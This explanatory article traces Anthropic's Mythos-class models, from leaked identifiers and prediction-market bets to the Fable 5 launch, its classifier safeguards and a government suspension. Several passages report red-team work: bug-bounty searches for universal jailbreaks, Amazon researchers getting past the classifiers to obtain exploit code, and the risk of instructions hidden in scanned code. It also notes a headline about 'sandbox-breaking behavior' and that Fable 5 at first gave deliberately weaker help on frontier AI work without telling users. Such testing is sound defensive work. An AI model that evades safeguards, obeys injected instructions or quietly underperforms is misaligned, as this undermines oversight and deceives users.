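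The Google Cloud quota entry does not support the more specific claim that Anthropic was bringing Mythos to Claude Code and Claude Security. The entry named neither product, and a Google Cloud quota applies to customers who call a model through Google. It also lacked the "1" from "claude-mythos-1-preview", so it doesn't show that a model called Mythos 1 existed.

The two findings are mixed evidence for a public release. People read the Google Cloud quota entry, which lacked the word "preview", as a sign that Mythos was leaving its preview stage, but the identifier reported six days later still ended in "preview". The simplest explanation is that Google left the word out of the entry because of how it names quotas. In that case, only the identifier is evidence about the kind of release, and it suggests restricted access. The AWS traces aren't evidence either way because they show nothing beyond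 the April offer.

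## What Anthropic had said about a wider release

Anthropic had said publicly that it aimed to release a model like Mythos to the public, so this was known without leaked code. It stated the aim on 7 April, when it announced Mythos Preview, and repeated it on 22 May, the day before Testing Catalog's article. In five statements between April and early June, it made a wider release conditional on safeguards, meaning classifiers and other measures that detect and block dangerous uses of a model. The timing it gave changed much more than this condition did.

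### The statements of 7 April

In the Project Glasswing announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", but that its "eventual goal" was to let users safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale, for security work and many other uses. It first needed "to make progress in developing cybersecurity (and other) safeguards" that would block a model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to launch new safeguards with an upcoming Opus model, so that it could improve them on a less risky model than Mythos Preview. It gave no date for a Mythos-class release.

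In a footnote to the system card published the same day, Anthropic said its decision to withhold the model did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company therefore held the model back at its own discretion, over concerns about hacking.

The card, published the day Anthropic announced the restriction, also outlines how the company would handle a public model with similar skills. Anthropic was monitoring partners' use of Mythos Preview for three kinds of activity: prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, high-risk work such as developing exploits, and usually harmless work such as looking for vulnerabilities. It did not block any of these automatically, because it had vetted the partners and wanted them to use the model for defence. In "general-release models with strong cyber capabilities", it planned to block prohibited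 uses and, in many or most cases, high-risk work.

On 7 April, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the whole paragraph about future releases in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He introduced it as "the bad news" for anyone who wasn't a trusted partner, but added that he could live with it because he found the security risks credible. His reaction helps explain why many people remembered the restriction better than the goal, since the immediate effect for most readers was that they couldn't use the model.

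### Trying the safeguards on Opus

That Opus model, Opus 4.7, arrived nine days later. Anthropic described it as the first model on which it was testing the new safeguards. These automatically blocked requests that suggested prohibited or high-risk security uses, the two categories that the system card had marked for blocking. Anthropic wrote that lessons from real use would help it work towards "a broad release of Mythos-class models".

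Security professionals could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program if the safeguards blocked their legitimate work. Members could use Anthropic's models without some of these safeguards for tasks such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission).

Opus 4.7 was a sensible model for such a trial because mistakes would do less harm. It was weaker than Mythos Preview at hacking, and Anthropic had also experimented with reducing its cyber abilities during training. Anthropic could use millions of ordinary requests to measure how often the classifiers stopped harmless work, and attempts at misuse to find where they failed. But the model's weakness at hacking also limited what Anthropic could learn. Attackers have more reason to look for a way around the safeguards when a model is better at writing exploits, so safeguards that worked on Opus 4.7 might not work on a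 Mythos-class model.

In its update of 22 May, after five weeks of trialling the safeguards on Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models as capable as Mythos Preview.

Tests of Opus 4.8 gave some evidence that the blocking worked. According to the model's system card, released on 28 May, it was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber evaluations without safeguards, but the two performed about equally with them. Opus 4.8 was still far behind Mythos Preview in this area, so the tests did not show how well the safeguards would work on the stronger model.

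### From "near future" to "coming weeks"

The 22 May update mostly covered partners' work with Mythos Preview, including the more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities they and Anthropic had found. Near the end, Anthropic said it would first expand Project Glasswing to more partners, working with the US and allied governments. After that, it looked forward to a general release of Mythos-class models "in the near future", "once we've developed the far stronger safeguards we need".

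Six days later, in its announcement of Opus 4.8, Anthropic wrote that it planned to release "a new class of model with even higher intelligence than Opus". It said that models at this level still needed stronger cyber safeguards before a general release, but that it was making "swift progress" and expected to bring Mythos-class models to all its customers "in the coming weeks". This was the first time the company had given even an approximate date.

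On 2 June Anthropic announced the Glasswing expansion. The new members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced security tools. Approving that many partners individually would be hard, so their need is a defensive reason for a general release. Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

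The same announcement was less definite about timing than the one five days earlier, and did not include the phrase "coming weeks". Anthropic was working "as quickly as we can" towards general access, but had "yet to develop" the "highly robust safeguards" this required. The safeguards had to be precise as well as strong, because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. The two announcements are consistent, since Anthropic could have expected to finish the safeguards within weeks. Still, somebody who read only the June announcement would probably have expected a longer wait than the seven days that remained before the public release.

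Anthropic also intended to scale up the Cyber Verification Program, which would give many more organisations Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks. By early June, the possible new users were therefore additional Glasswing partners, verified security professionals and the general public. Anthropic had made new safeguards a condition of access only for the general public, while the programme was meant to remove some safeguards for verified professionals.

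### Mythos Preview and Mythos-class models

In April, Anthropic ruled out general availability for Mythos Preview but made it a long-term goal for Mythos-class models. In May, it promised Mythos-class models, which was consistent with the April statement. It kept to both in June, when it put Claude Fable 5, a different Mythos-class model, on general sale.

The distinction between Mythos Preview and a public Mythos-class model matters only because of the safeguards. Partners used Mythos Preview without automatic blocking, and a public model would have it. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview because of what it could do, and any Mythos-class model can, by definition, do roughly the same things.

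Anthropic later explained its products in this way. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a later model, states that the company developed the Fable models to release Mythos-level capabilities more broadly, with safeguards that "block or limit" performance in risky areas. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only vetted organisations can use the Mythos version. This later use of the distinction doesn't prove what Anthropic had in mind in April, but the blocking plan in the April system card already suggested the same approach.

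With this distinction, Anthropic's written statements don't contradict each other. Whether it is consistent to call a capability too dangerous for the public and then sell it to them still depends on how well the safeguards work.

News reports of the 28 May statement differed on whether Anthropic planned to release Mythos itself or new models of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) kept Anthropic's wording and wrote that "a Mythos-class model" should reach all customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) also referred to new models, but pointed out that their hacking skills would be comparable to those of a technology Anthropic had called too dangerous for the general public. KSL's *Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos in coming weeks, launches Opus 4.8* reported that Anthropic was working to release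 "its powerful, market-moving Mythos model" itself, which would have meant going back on its April statement.

If "Mythos 1" was the April model under a different name, offering it to everyone would have gone against what Anthropic said in April. Releasing a new Mythos-class model to the public would have been consistent with the company's April goal, provided the safeguards were ready. Giving approved customers access to either model would also have been consistent with that goal.

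### Testing Catalog's "notable shift"

Testing Catalog's article quoted the 22 May update's sentence about a general release and called it a "notable shift" from Anthropic's earlier position. According to the article, Anthropic had previously said that Mythos would remain restricted.

That summary is wrong if "Mythos" means the whole class, because Anthropic had said from the start that its goal was a broad release. If "Mythos" means Mythos Preview, the summary is accurate, but then Anthropic's position did not change. The sentence that Testing Catalog quoted is about Mythos-class models, and Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the public in the May update.

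Anthropic's other April documents make it unlikely that letting "users" deploy models "at scale" meant access for only a few thousand approved companies. The system card refers to general-release models with strong cyber capabilities, and the Opus 4.7 announcement refers to a broad release.

What did change was the timing, as Anthropic's own phrases show:

| Date | Timing of a Mythos-class release | What had to come first |
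|---|---|---|
| 7 April | "our eventual goal" | "progress in developing cybersecurity (and other) safeguards" |
| 16 April | "our eventual goal" | lessons from the safeguards on Opus 4.7 |
| 22 May | "in the near future" | "the far stronger safeguards we need" |
| 28 May | "in the coming weeks" | "stronger cyber safeguards" |
| 2 June | "as quickly as we can" | "highly robust safeguards" |

Anthropic's condition for a wider release was always about safeguards. Its wording became more demanding between April and May, from "progress" to "far stronger", although Anthropic never defined either term. A cautious reader on 22 May could have taken "far stronger" as a sign that a release was some way off. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), published when the public model came out, also reported that broader access had depended on sufficient safeguards since Anthropic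 first previewed Mythos.

Moving from "eventual" to "near future" was a real change, and Testing Catalog correctly saw which way Anthropic was heading, but in calling it a "notable shift" it mistook a shorter timetable for a change of policy. The article's opening sentence is more accurate because it describes only a change of pace, with Mythos moving closer to broader availability than Anthropic's "original guidance suggested". The bigger change in timing came on 28 May, five days after the article.

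The article also overstated a smaller point. According to the article, the update said Mythos was now helping to protect "a wider range of organizations", including open-source projects. But the update put the number of partners at about 50, as the April announcement had implied, and the expansion was still to come. The description is partly right, because Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

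### Preparing a product before its safeguards are ready

Geryani's headline in May contrasted Anthropic's position that Mythos wasn't public yet with the repeated appearances of "Mythos 1". Anthropic had promised to develop safeguards and then release a Mythos-class model. On 22 May it admitted that it didn't have those safeguards. By the next day, outsiders had found a menu entry and a line of text about access to Mythos in two products. Geryani's contrast suggests the objection that if Anthropic was already building the product, it wasn't waiting for the safeguards as it had promised.

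The usual reply is that code can be ready before it is released. OffSeq assumed this without arguing for it. It said the public release was delayed until strong guardrails were in place, and it also took the references in the products as preparation for that release. Tech Jacks Solutions came closer to arguing for the reply by distinguishing technical readiness from permission to release. The distinction in Shore's textbook between deploying code and releasing it also supports the reply.

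The reply is convincing on the promise itself. Anthropic's condition was always about making models generally available, and a line of text in a menu doesn't give anyone access to a model. Safeguards also have to work inside the products people use, so it makes sense for engineers to start some of the product work before the safeguards are finished. And if the text was meant for approved customers, which is the most likely explanation of the May findings, the condition didn't apply to it. Anthropic would have broken its promise if ordinary customers had been able to use a Mythos-class model before the safeguards were ready, and no report of the sightings describes that.

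A more modest objection is harder to dismiss, which is that a company that has built a product and chosen a launch date has a reason to decide that its safeguards are good enough. On 28 May, Anthropic told all its customers to expect Mythos-class models within weeks, while the safeguards were still unfinished. That public commitment is the best evidence for this concern, and the hidden menu entry created little pressure by comparison.

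On 2 June, Anthropic had yet to develop the safeguards it needed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* reports that on 9 June the company announced it had been improving them "over the past few months" and that they were "now robust enough for a general release". The most likely explanation is that the work was nearly complete on 2 June and Anthropic was waiting for final tests or a final decision. It had been trying out earlier versions on Opus since April, and a week would be very little time to develop such safeguards from scratch.

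Anthropic both set the condition and judged when it had met it, so the launch date may also have influenced the decision. Its statements from April to 2 June can't rule this out, because none includes a measurable standard, such as how many attempts at misuse the safeguards had to stop.

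## How the press and prediction markets read the report

Less than 14 hours after Testing Catalog published its article, the technology site Techlusive ran a retelling by Divya. Mint, ITdaily and BleepingComputer also covered the story, and other sites then retold BleepingComputer's article. Several of these versions made a public launch sound closer than the findings suggested. Traders on prediction markets were also betting on when Anthropic would release Mythos, and the market prices give some idea of how much the sightings changed traders' expectations.

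### From a few strings to a "public rollout"

Mint credited Testing Catalog and repeated most of its report, including the correct identifier and the points about the cloud traces, the menu entry and the dashboard. But it dropped the word "temporarily", so readers weren't told that the "Mythos 1" entry some users had seen in Claude was gone. Mint suggested that Anthropic might be bringing the model closer to "general access" through Claude Code and Claude Security, but left out Testing Catalog's remark that Claude Security showed no sign of moving beyond enterprise customers.

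Mint reported that the references were in "Anthropic's source code" and called the findings "leaks", which together suggest that somebody had obtained the company's private code. The confusion started with Testing Catalog's vague phrase "the source code", which could equally describe a few lines of text in files sent to every user.

Mint did add something useful. It quoted Anthropic's admission that the safeguards were not ready, which Testing Catalog had left out.

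In the same update, Anthropic had looked forward to a public release "in the near future". Mint saw this as a "change in stance" towards release, but Divya wrote that Anthropic had just called a public release unlikely "anytime soon", which made the sighting seem to contradict company policy. Divya's article also called Project Glasswing "Project Mythos" and said about 40 organisations had access, when Anthropic's latest figure was about 50. Divya also wrote that the code references vanished along with the menu entry, but Testing Catalog had described only the entry as temporary.

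Even so, Divya's interpretation was among the most careful. The article mentioned an accident, internal testing and controlled access for partners as possible explanations, and noted that nothing official confirmed a public rollout.

ITdaily made the plainest factual mistake, writing that Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos "earlier this month", meaning May, when Anthropic announced it on 7 April. It also called Mythos an "AI security agent", although it is a general-purpose model. More seriously, it misquoted Anthropic, reporting that the company would consider "releasing Mythos-class models in the future". Anthropic had written "near future", made the release depend on safeguards, and said that it intended to release the models, not that it would consider doing so.

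ITdaily cited The Register, a technology news site, for the signs of a wider rollout and Testing Catalog for the menu label. ITdaily also reported that the White House had disagreed with Anthropic in April about offering the model to more organisations. Government opposition could have delayed a wider release even if the product and its safeguards were ready.

BleepingComputer's headline said cautiously that Mythos "may be coming to Claude Code", but its opening line went further and said Anthropic was apparently "preparing for the public rollout" of the model. OffSeq's automated system fetched the article on 26 May and finished a summary about a minute later, without the hedges. The summary stated that Anthropic "is preparing to publicly roll out" Mythos and that the model's brief appearance in the two products indicated "imminent broader availability". It also gave the number of serious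 flaws Mythos had found as "thousands" in one paragraph and "tens of thousands" in the next, and stated that "this is not a cloud service", although partners accessed the model through cloud services.

Yellow's *Anthropic Moves Restricted Claude Mythos Model Closer To Public Release* drew on BleepingComputer and Cyber Security News. It took the identifier "claude-mythos-1-preview" as a sign of "preparation for a wider rollout", although the word "preview" pointed to restricted access. Yellow also wrote that Anthropic had kept Mythos restricted after it found more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities. The order is wrong, since Anthropic restricted the model in April and published that count on 22 May. The count covers flaws rated "high" as well as "critical".

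Windows Report credited BleepingComputer with spotting Mythos first, though Testing Catalog almost certainly did. It told readers directly under the headline that Anthropic had not confirmed a public rollout.

Mint, Divya, ITdaily and OffSeq do not describe any checks of their own, such as searching the code, interviewing a user who had seen the entry or asking Anthropic about it. The retellings of BleepingComputer's article don't mention any test by BleepingComputer either. The sites were mostly repeating one article and a handful of screenshots, so a reader who saw the story on five sites could easily have mistaken them for five separate confirmations.

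WaveSpeed's *Claude Mythos 1 access status* (2026), written for developers who wanted to know whether they could use the model yet, was more sceptical. Its answer was "no, almost certainly not", and it complained that half the posts on the subject treated a model identifier in source code as a launch.

### What the price of a contract means

Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a future event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who buys at 30 cents breaks even on average if the event has a 30% chance. People who think the chance is higher have a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, and people who think it is lower have a reason to sell, which pushes it down. The price in cents is therefore roughly the traders' combined estimate of the probability, in per cent.

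The estimate is rough when few people are trading. Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 30, 2026?* (2026), a page that tracks Polymarket prices, had the 30 June contract at 32% on 25 April, down from 43% two days earlier. Only about $1,900 had changed hands in the previous 24 hours. (The page also shows an end date of 30 April, probably left over from an earlier contract in the series.)

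Kalshi's prices on 3 June were inconsistent. ClearMarket's *Will Anthropic release Mythos by 2025?* (2026), whose title has the wrong year, lists a 94% chance of a release before 1 November and an 89% chance of one before 1 January. These can't both be right, because any model released before November has also been released before January. Traders had put $211 into the first contract and $159 into the second over the previous day, and a five-point difference means very little in markets this small.

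Polymarket's rules for *Claude Mythos released by…?* excluded the kind of evidence Testing Catalog had found. "Labeling errors, placeholder text, or version names displayed on the website" did not count as a release unless the public could use the model. A "Mythos 1" entry in a menu could change what traders expected to happen later, but it could not make a contract pay out.

By 2 May, three weeks before Testing Catalog's report, the same rules listed "Claude Mythos 1" and "Claude Mythos 5" as examples of names that would qualify. "Mythos 1" was an obvious guess for the next model's name, and someone faking a screenshot could have made it too, so the name alone is weak evidence that the screenshots were genuine.

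### Prices before and after the sightings

Two other sites that display Polymarket's data show prices for part of May. Papermarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?* listed the 30 June contract at 21% on 2 May, and BetaPoly's page of the same name listed it at 11% on 12 May. The price had risen to about 35% by 28 May, according to Polymarket's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by July 31, 2026?*, which also lists related contracts. The later prices in the table come from Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 15, 2026?* (2026), ClearMarket and an automated market report by Octagon AI.

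| Date | Market | Release by | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April | Polymarket | 30 June | 32% |
| 2 May | Polymarket | 30 June | 21% |
| 12 May | Polymarket | 30 June | 11% |
| 28 May | Polymarket | 30 June | about 35% |
| 30 May | Polymarket | 15 June | 11% |
| 3 June | Kalshi | before 1 July | 21% |
| 9 June, before the announcement | Kalshi | before 15 June | 61% |
| 9 June, after the announcement | Kalshi | before 15 June | 1% |

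The passage of time is enough to explain the fall between 25 April and 12 May. A contract with a fixed deadline loses value as the days pass without a release, unless news makes a release more likely.

The effect of Testing Catalog's 23 May article cannot be measured from these prices, because the rise from 11% to 35% spans 16 days that included other news. The Google Cloud entry surfaced on 17 May, and Anthropic published its update on 22 May. Anthropic's promise of a release "in the coming weeks" came on 28 May and may have affected that day's price too. Even hourly prices might not isolate the article's effect, since it came out only a day after the update and quoted it.

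The report did not fully convince traders. Even if it caused the whole rise in prices, they still thought on 28 May that a release by the end of June was less likely than not.

In the Polymarket snapshot from 28 May, the 31 July contract rose from 33 cents to about 47 in roughly an hour. That would fit a reaction to Anthropic's promise, though the snapshot shows only how long ago each trade took place, not the time of day. The contract had only 29 traders, and the largest of these trades was worth $224.

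On 30 May, traders knew about all the May sightings and Anthropic's promise, yet they put the chance of a release by 15 June at only 11%, down 5.5 points in a day. Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public on 9 June. Kalshi's traders also expected a longer wait, and on 3 June they gave a release before July a 21% chance and one before August 68%.

Prices climbed over the next few days. Octagon AI records the contract for a release before 1 July rising from 27% to 38% on 4 June, and from 42% to 60% on 6 June. The contract for 15 June rose from 18% to 28% on 7 June. Octagon AI attributes the last rise to posts on X and reports by journalists that Anthropic would release Mythos on 9 June. This explanation is machine-written and warrants caution, but it makes sense, because a reported launch date helps traders choose between June and December far more than an undated menu entry does.

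Code sightings may have helped as well, since the "Oceanus" identifier had appeared on 3 June, the day before the first of these jumps.

### The same release, settled two ways

Kalshi's contracts paid out only if Anthropic released "a model called Mythos" to the public. An expensive subscription would count, but a closed beta would not. The chance of a payout was therefore the product of two probabilities:

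P(payout) = P(public release of a Mythos-class model in time) × P(the public model is called Mythos, if there is one)

The contracts depended on the public model's name, so they could fall even as a release became certain. This happened on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and limited Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Kalshi's contract for 15 June fell from 61% to 1%, and the one for a release before August fell from 92% to 10%. People who had bought these contracts because they correctly expected a public Mythos-class model that summer lost most of their money.

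The risk of a different name was already visible in April, when Manifold's *Will "Mythos-class" model be called Mythos?*, a small play-money market, put the chance of a public model called Mythos at 59%. Kalshi's 89% on 3 June left at most 11% for all the ways its contract could fail, including a different name. Its traders had either overlooked the wording or become much surer of the name since April. The "Mythos 1" label could have made them surer because it looked like the name of a finished product, but the prices don't show why they bought.

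The rules of Polymarket's later contracts, such as *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?*, accepted any model that Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class", and Fable 5 clearly qualified. It was less clear whether Fable 5 met the rules of the older contracts, which required either the name "Claude Mythos" or confirmation that the model was the one exposed in a data leak in March. Fable 5 had a different name. The argument for counting it was that Anthropic described its twin, Mythos 5, as "the latest update for Mythos Preview", though an updated model is not obviously the same model.

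Traders had little doubt about the result. Polymarket's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 15, 2026?*, which kept the older rule, traded at 99.9 cents after the launch. Polymarket soon listed the contracts for 9, 10, 15 and 30 June and for 31 July at 100% Yes. When it opened a market on the next such model, *Next Mythos-class model released by August 31, 2026?*, it began the rules by stating that Anthropic had released "the Mythos-class model Claude Fable 5" on 9 June.

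Some Kalshi traders accused the company of enforcing its rules arbitrarily to avoid paying, according to Octagon AI, while others replied that the wording had been there all along. The rules, as reproduced in Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, carelessly named OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, as the source for verifying the outcome.

Kalshi's original series of contracts counted only models named "Mythos". Hari (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*, reports that its contracts for releases before 15 June, 1 July, 1 August and 1 September all settled as No. A separate Kalshi series counted models branded either "Mythos" or "Fable", and it paid out in September when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 the same day, but again only for vetted organisations. Within an hour of that news, the original series' contract for a release by the end of the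 year traded as high as 39 cents and as low as 13. Hari attributes this to buyers reacting to the name in the headline, and sellers then reading who was allowed to use the model.

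## What Anthropic released in June and August 2026

The traders' dispute over Fable 5 arose because Anthropic had released one model under two names. On 9 June it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and gave Claude Mythos 5 to organisations it had already approved. In the system card, Anthropic describes them as two configurations of a new language model with the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. Fable 5 has extra safeguards to prevent misuse.

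### One model under two names

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, presents Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use". Anthropic explained in a footnote that "Fable" comes from the Latin *fabula*, "that which is told", which is akin to the Greek *mythos*, and that it chose separate names because the safeguards differ.

Anthropic used the names inconsistently. Members of Project Glasswing received Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards off. Some biology researchers were to receive a version with only the biology and chemistry safeguards off, which the announcement calls Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another.

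Mythos 5 was an upgrade for organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected them to find it "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" the older model in most cases. On ExploitBench, a test of cyber skills such as writing exploits, Mythos 5 scored 78%, compared with 69% for Mythos Preview and 40% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Anthropic's developer documentation describes Mythos 5 as the successor to Mythos Preview and links to a guide for moving directly from one to the other, with no "Mythos 1" step in between.

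Anthropic did not explain in the announcement or the documentation why the number was 5. It probably refers to the generation, since The Decoder places both models in "the fifth Claude generation" and the older model families also started at their generation's number. Sonnet 5 followed three weeks after Fable 5, and Opus 5 was out by September. Anthropic could nevertheless have planned in May to number the Mythos family separately, starting with "Mythos 1", and changed its mind before the launch.

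Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That was less than half the price of Mythos Preview and twice the price of Opus 4.8. Developers could request Fable 5 as "claude-fable-5" from Anthropic or through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. The restricted model's identifier was "claude-mythos-5", and Anthropic told interested customers to contact their account team at Anthropic, AWS or Google Cloud.

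Anthropic included Fable 5 in individual subscriptions only until 22 June because it could not predict demand. After that, subscribers would have to pay separately to use the model until the company had enough computing capacity to make it a standard part of their plans.

### How Fable 5 handles a risky request

Suppose a subscriber using Anthropic's app asks Fable 5 to write a program that exploits a flaw in a web server. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems separate from Fable 5, check both the request and the model's output. They look for four subjects:

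- cybersecurity;
- biology and chemistry;
- distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers;
- the development of frontier AI models.

This request concerns cybersecurity, so a classifier stops Fable 5 from answering. The app passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, then the most recent Opus model, and notifies the user of the switch. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards and may still refuse. If the classifier blocked a harmless question by mistake, the user gets an answer from a somewhat weaker model.

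If a developer's program sends the same request to "claude-fable-5", Anthropic's servers block it by default and do not switch to another model. The response looks like a normal, successful one, except that it gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped and identifies the classifier responsible. The developer can have Anthropic's servers retry with another model, or have their own program do so. Anthropic does not charge for a request that Fable 5 refuses before producing any output.

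Because of the transfer, Fable 5's abilities vary by subject. It performs about as well as Mythos 5 on subjects that don't trigger the classifiers, but the system card puts it at roughly the level of Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because Opus 4.8 handles them.

The classifiers also block many requests that are not dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), posted at the end of June, they block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, since both defenders and attackers look for them. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Someone who finds a small gap in the classifiers will then usually reach only material in this margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

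This was stricter than Anthropic's April plan, which did not include blocking the search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that includes both justified and mistaken switches. A programmer who works on security would probably see far more switches than the average user.

The restriction on biology was even broader, and most biology requests went to Opus 4.8. One reason was an exercise in which six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in language models, used Mythos 5 to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist outperformed all three with a plant disease specialist. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach its threshold for help with novel biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

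In Anthropic's cyber evaluations, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, but nobody was trying to evade them. Testers in a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, did try. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model act as if its safeguards were absent. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such methods. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch people using them, and it began keeping all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days to help with this.

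Anthropic changed one safeguard within two days of the launch. At first, it deliberately made Fable 5 give less effective help to people building frontier AI models, without telling them. The Decoder reported that Anthropic did this with techniques such as altering the prompt. According to the system card's list of changes, by 11 June Anthropic had switched to transferring these requests to an Opus model, as it did for the other subjects.

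Unlike Anthropic's earlier statements about safeguards, the test results gave outsiders something concrete to judge. The company also said it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch, which helps explain how the safeguards were ready a week after Anthropic had described them as "yet to" be developed.

### The suspension of 12 June and the return

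On the afternoon of 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a US government export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note for businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that such controls can also apply when a company's software automatically passes a foreign employee's requests to the model.

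Anthropic said the government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. The company later linked the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the researchers got past the classifiers but did not gain access to any ability specific to a Mythos-class model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, although it named the models it had compared.

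Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July in its own products, including Claude Code, with the three cloud platforms to follow. It was still talking to the government about access to Mythos 5 for the remaining Glasswing partners.

Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic also committed to giving government testers earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, reporting serious jailbreaks promptly, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work, and Anthropic's post does not describe any of it as a condition set by the government.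 Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Subscriptions were supposed to include Fable 5 for fourteen days, but the interruption took up ten of them. Anthropic offered subscribers another week, until 7 July, during which they could use up to half their weekly usage allowance on the model.

### Mythos 5 in Claude Security

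On 21 August, Anthropic began using Mythos 5, its restricted model, to run Claude Security scans. Any Claude Enterprise customer could use the scans without the individual approval that Glasswing members had needed, even if Anthropic had not approved that customer to use the model directly.

Anthropic justified this by arguing that the risk is greatest when a person has direct access to the model, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards an attack. It argued that the risk is much lower if the user can receive only a specific output, such as a patch.

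In Claude Security, the user still selects a repository and receives rated findings with suggested fixes. Mythos 5 does the scanning in the background, and the user can't prompt it to write an exploit or do any other task.

Anthropic says the scan "does not extend Mythos access to other surfaces", so opening Claude Code to make the repair doesn't lift the restriction. A person must approve each patch before anyone can apply it.

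Claude Security and Fable 5 use the same underlying model but limit it differently. Fable 5 lets customers ask about anything, but classifiers stop the model from answering on dangerous subjects. Claude Security applies the model to one of those subjects, finding vulnerabilities, without letting customers ask it questions. In August, an Enterprise customer could therefore use a scan to find vulnerabilities that Fable 5's classifiers would have stopped it from looking for in a chat.

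The design still leaves some risk. A precise description of a flaw also helps an attacker, and the same open-source component may be running at thousands of other companies. Anthropic describes the product as a way to scan "code you own", but its announcement doesn't explain how it checks ownership. Someone could also hide instructions to the model in the code it reads. Anthropic mentioned measures to keep Mythos 5 within its assigned task, but it was describing security products that other companies were building on the model. An attacker who gets a list of flaws from a scan still has to write the exploits and carry out the attack without Mythos 5.

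### The current Fable and Mythos models

Anthropic has updated both models twice since August. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. Fable 5.1 also had looser cyber safeguards in one respect, because it would let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, according to Anthropic's system card for the 5.1 models. Ordinary customers could ask for this work directly, eleven days after Enterprise customers had begun to get it through Mythos scans.

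In October, Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three levels of access, and security teams could apply for the one that suited their work. The programme now covered Mythos 5.1 as well as Opus and Sonnet models. Existing Glasswing members were to move to a level called Specialized Access.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are the current versions. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that they cost about 20% less than the previous versions. Developers request the public model as "claude-fable-5-2", according to NewsBricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. Organisations must apply for direct access to Mythos 5.2 through the Cyber Verification Program or a similar programme for the life sciences.

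| Date in 2026 | General availability | Approved organisations only | Price per million tokens, sent / produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | none | Mythos Preview | $25 / $125 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | $10 / $50 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | $10 / $50 for Fable 5.1 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | $8 / $40 |

In early testing, Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The new classifiers still block penetration testing and exploit writing. Blocked cyber requests go to Opus 4.8, as they did in June, while blocked biology requests go to the newer Opus 5.

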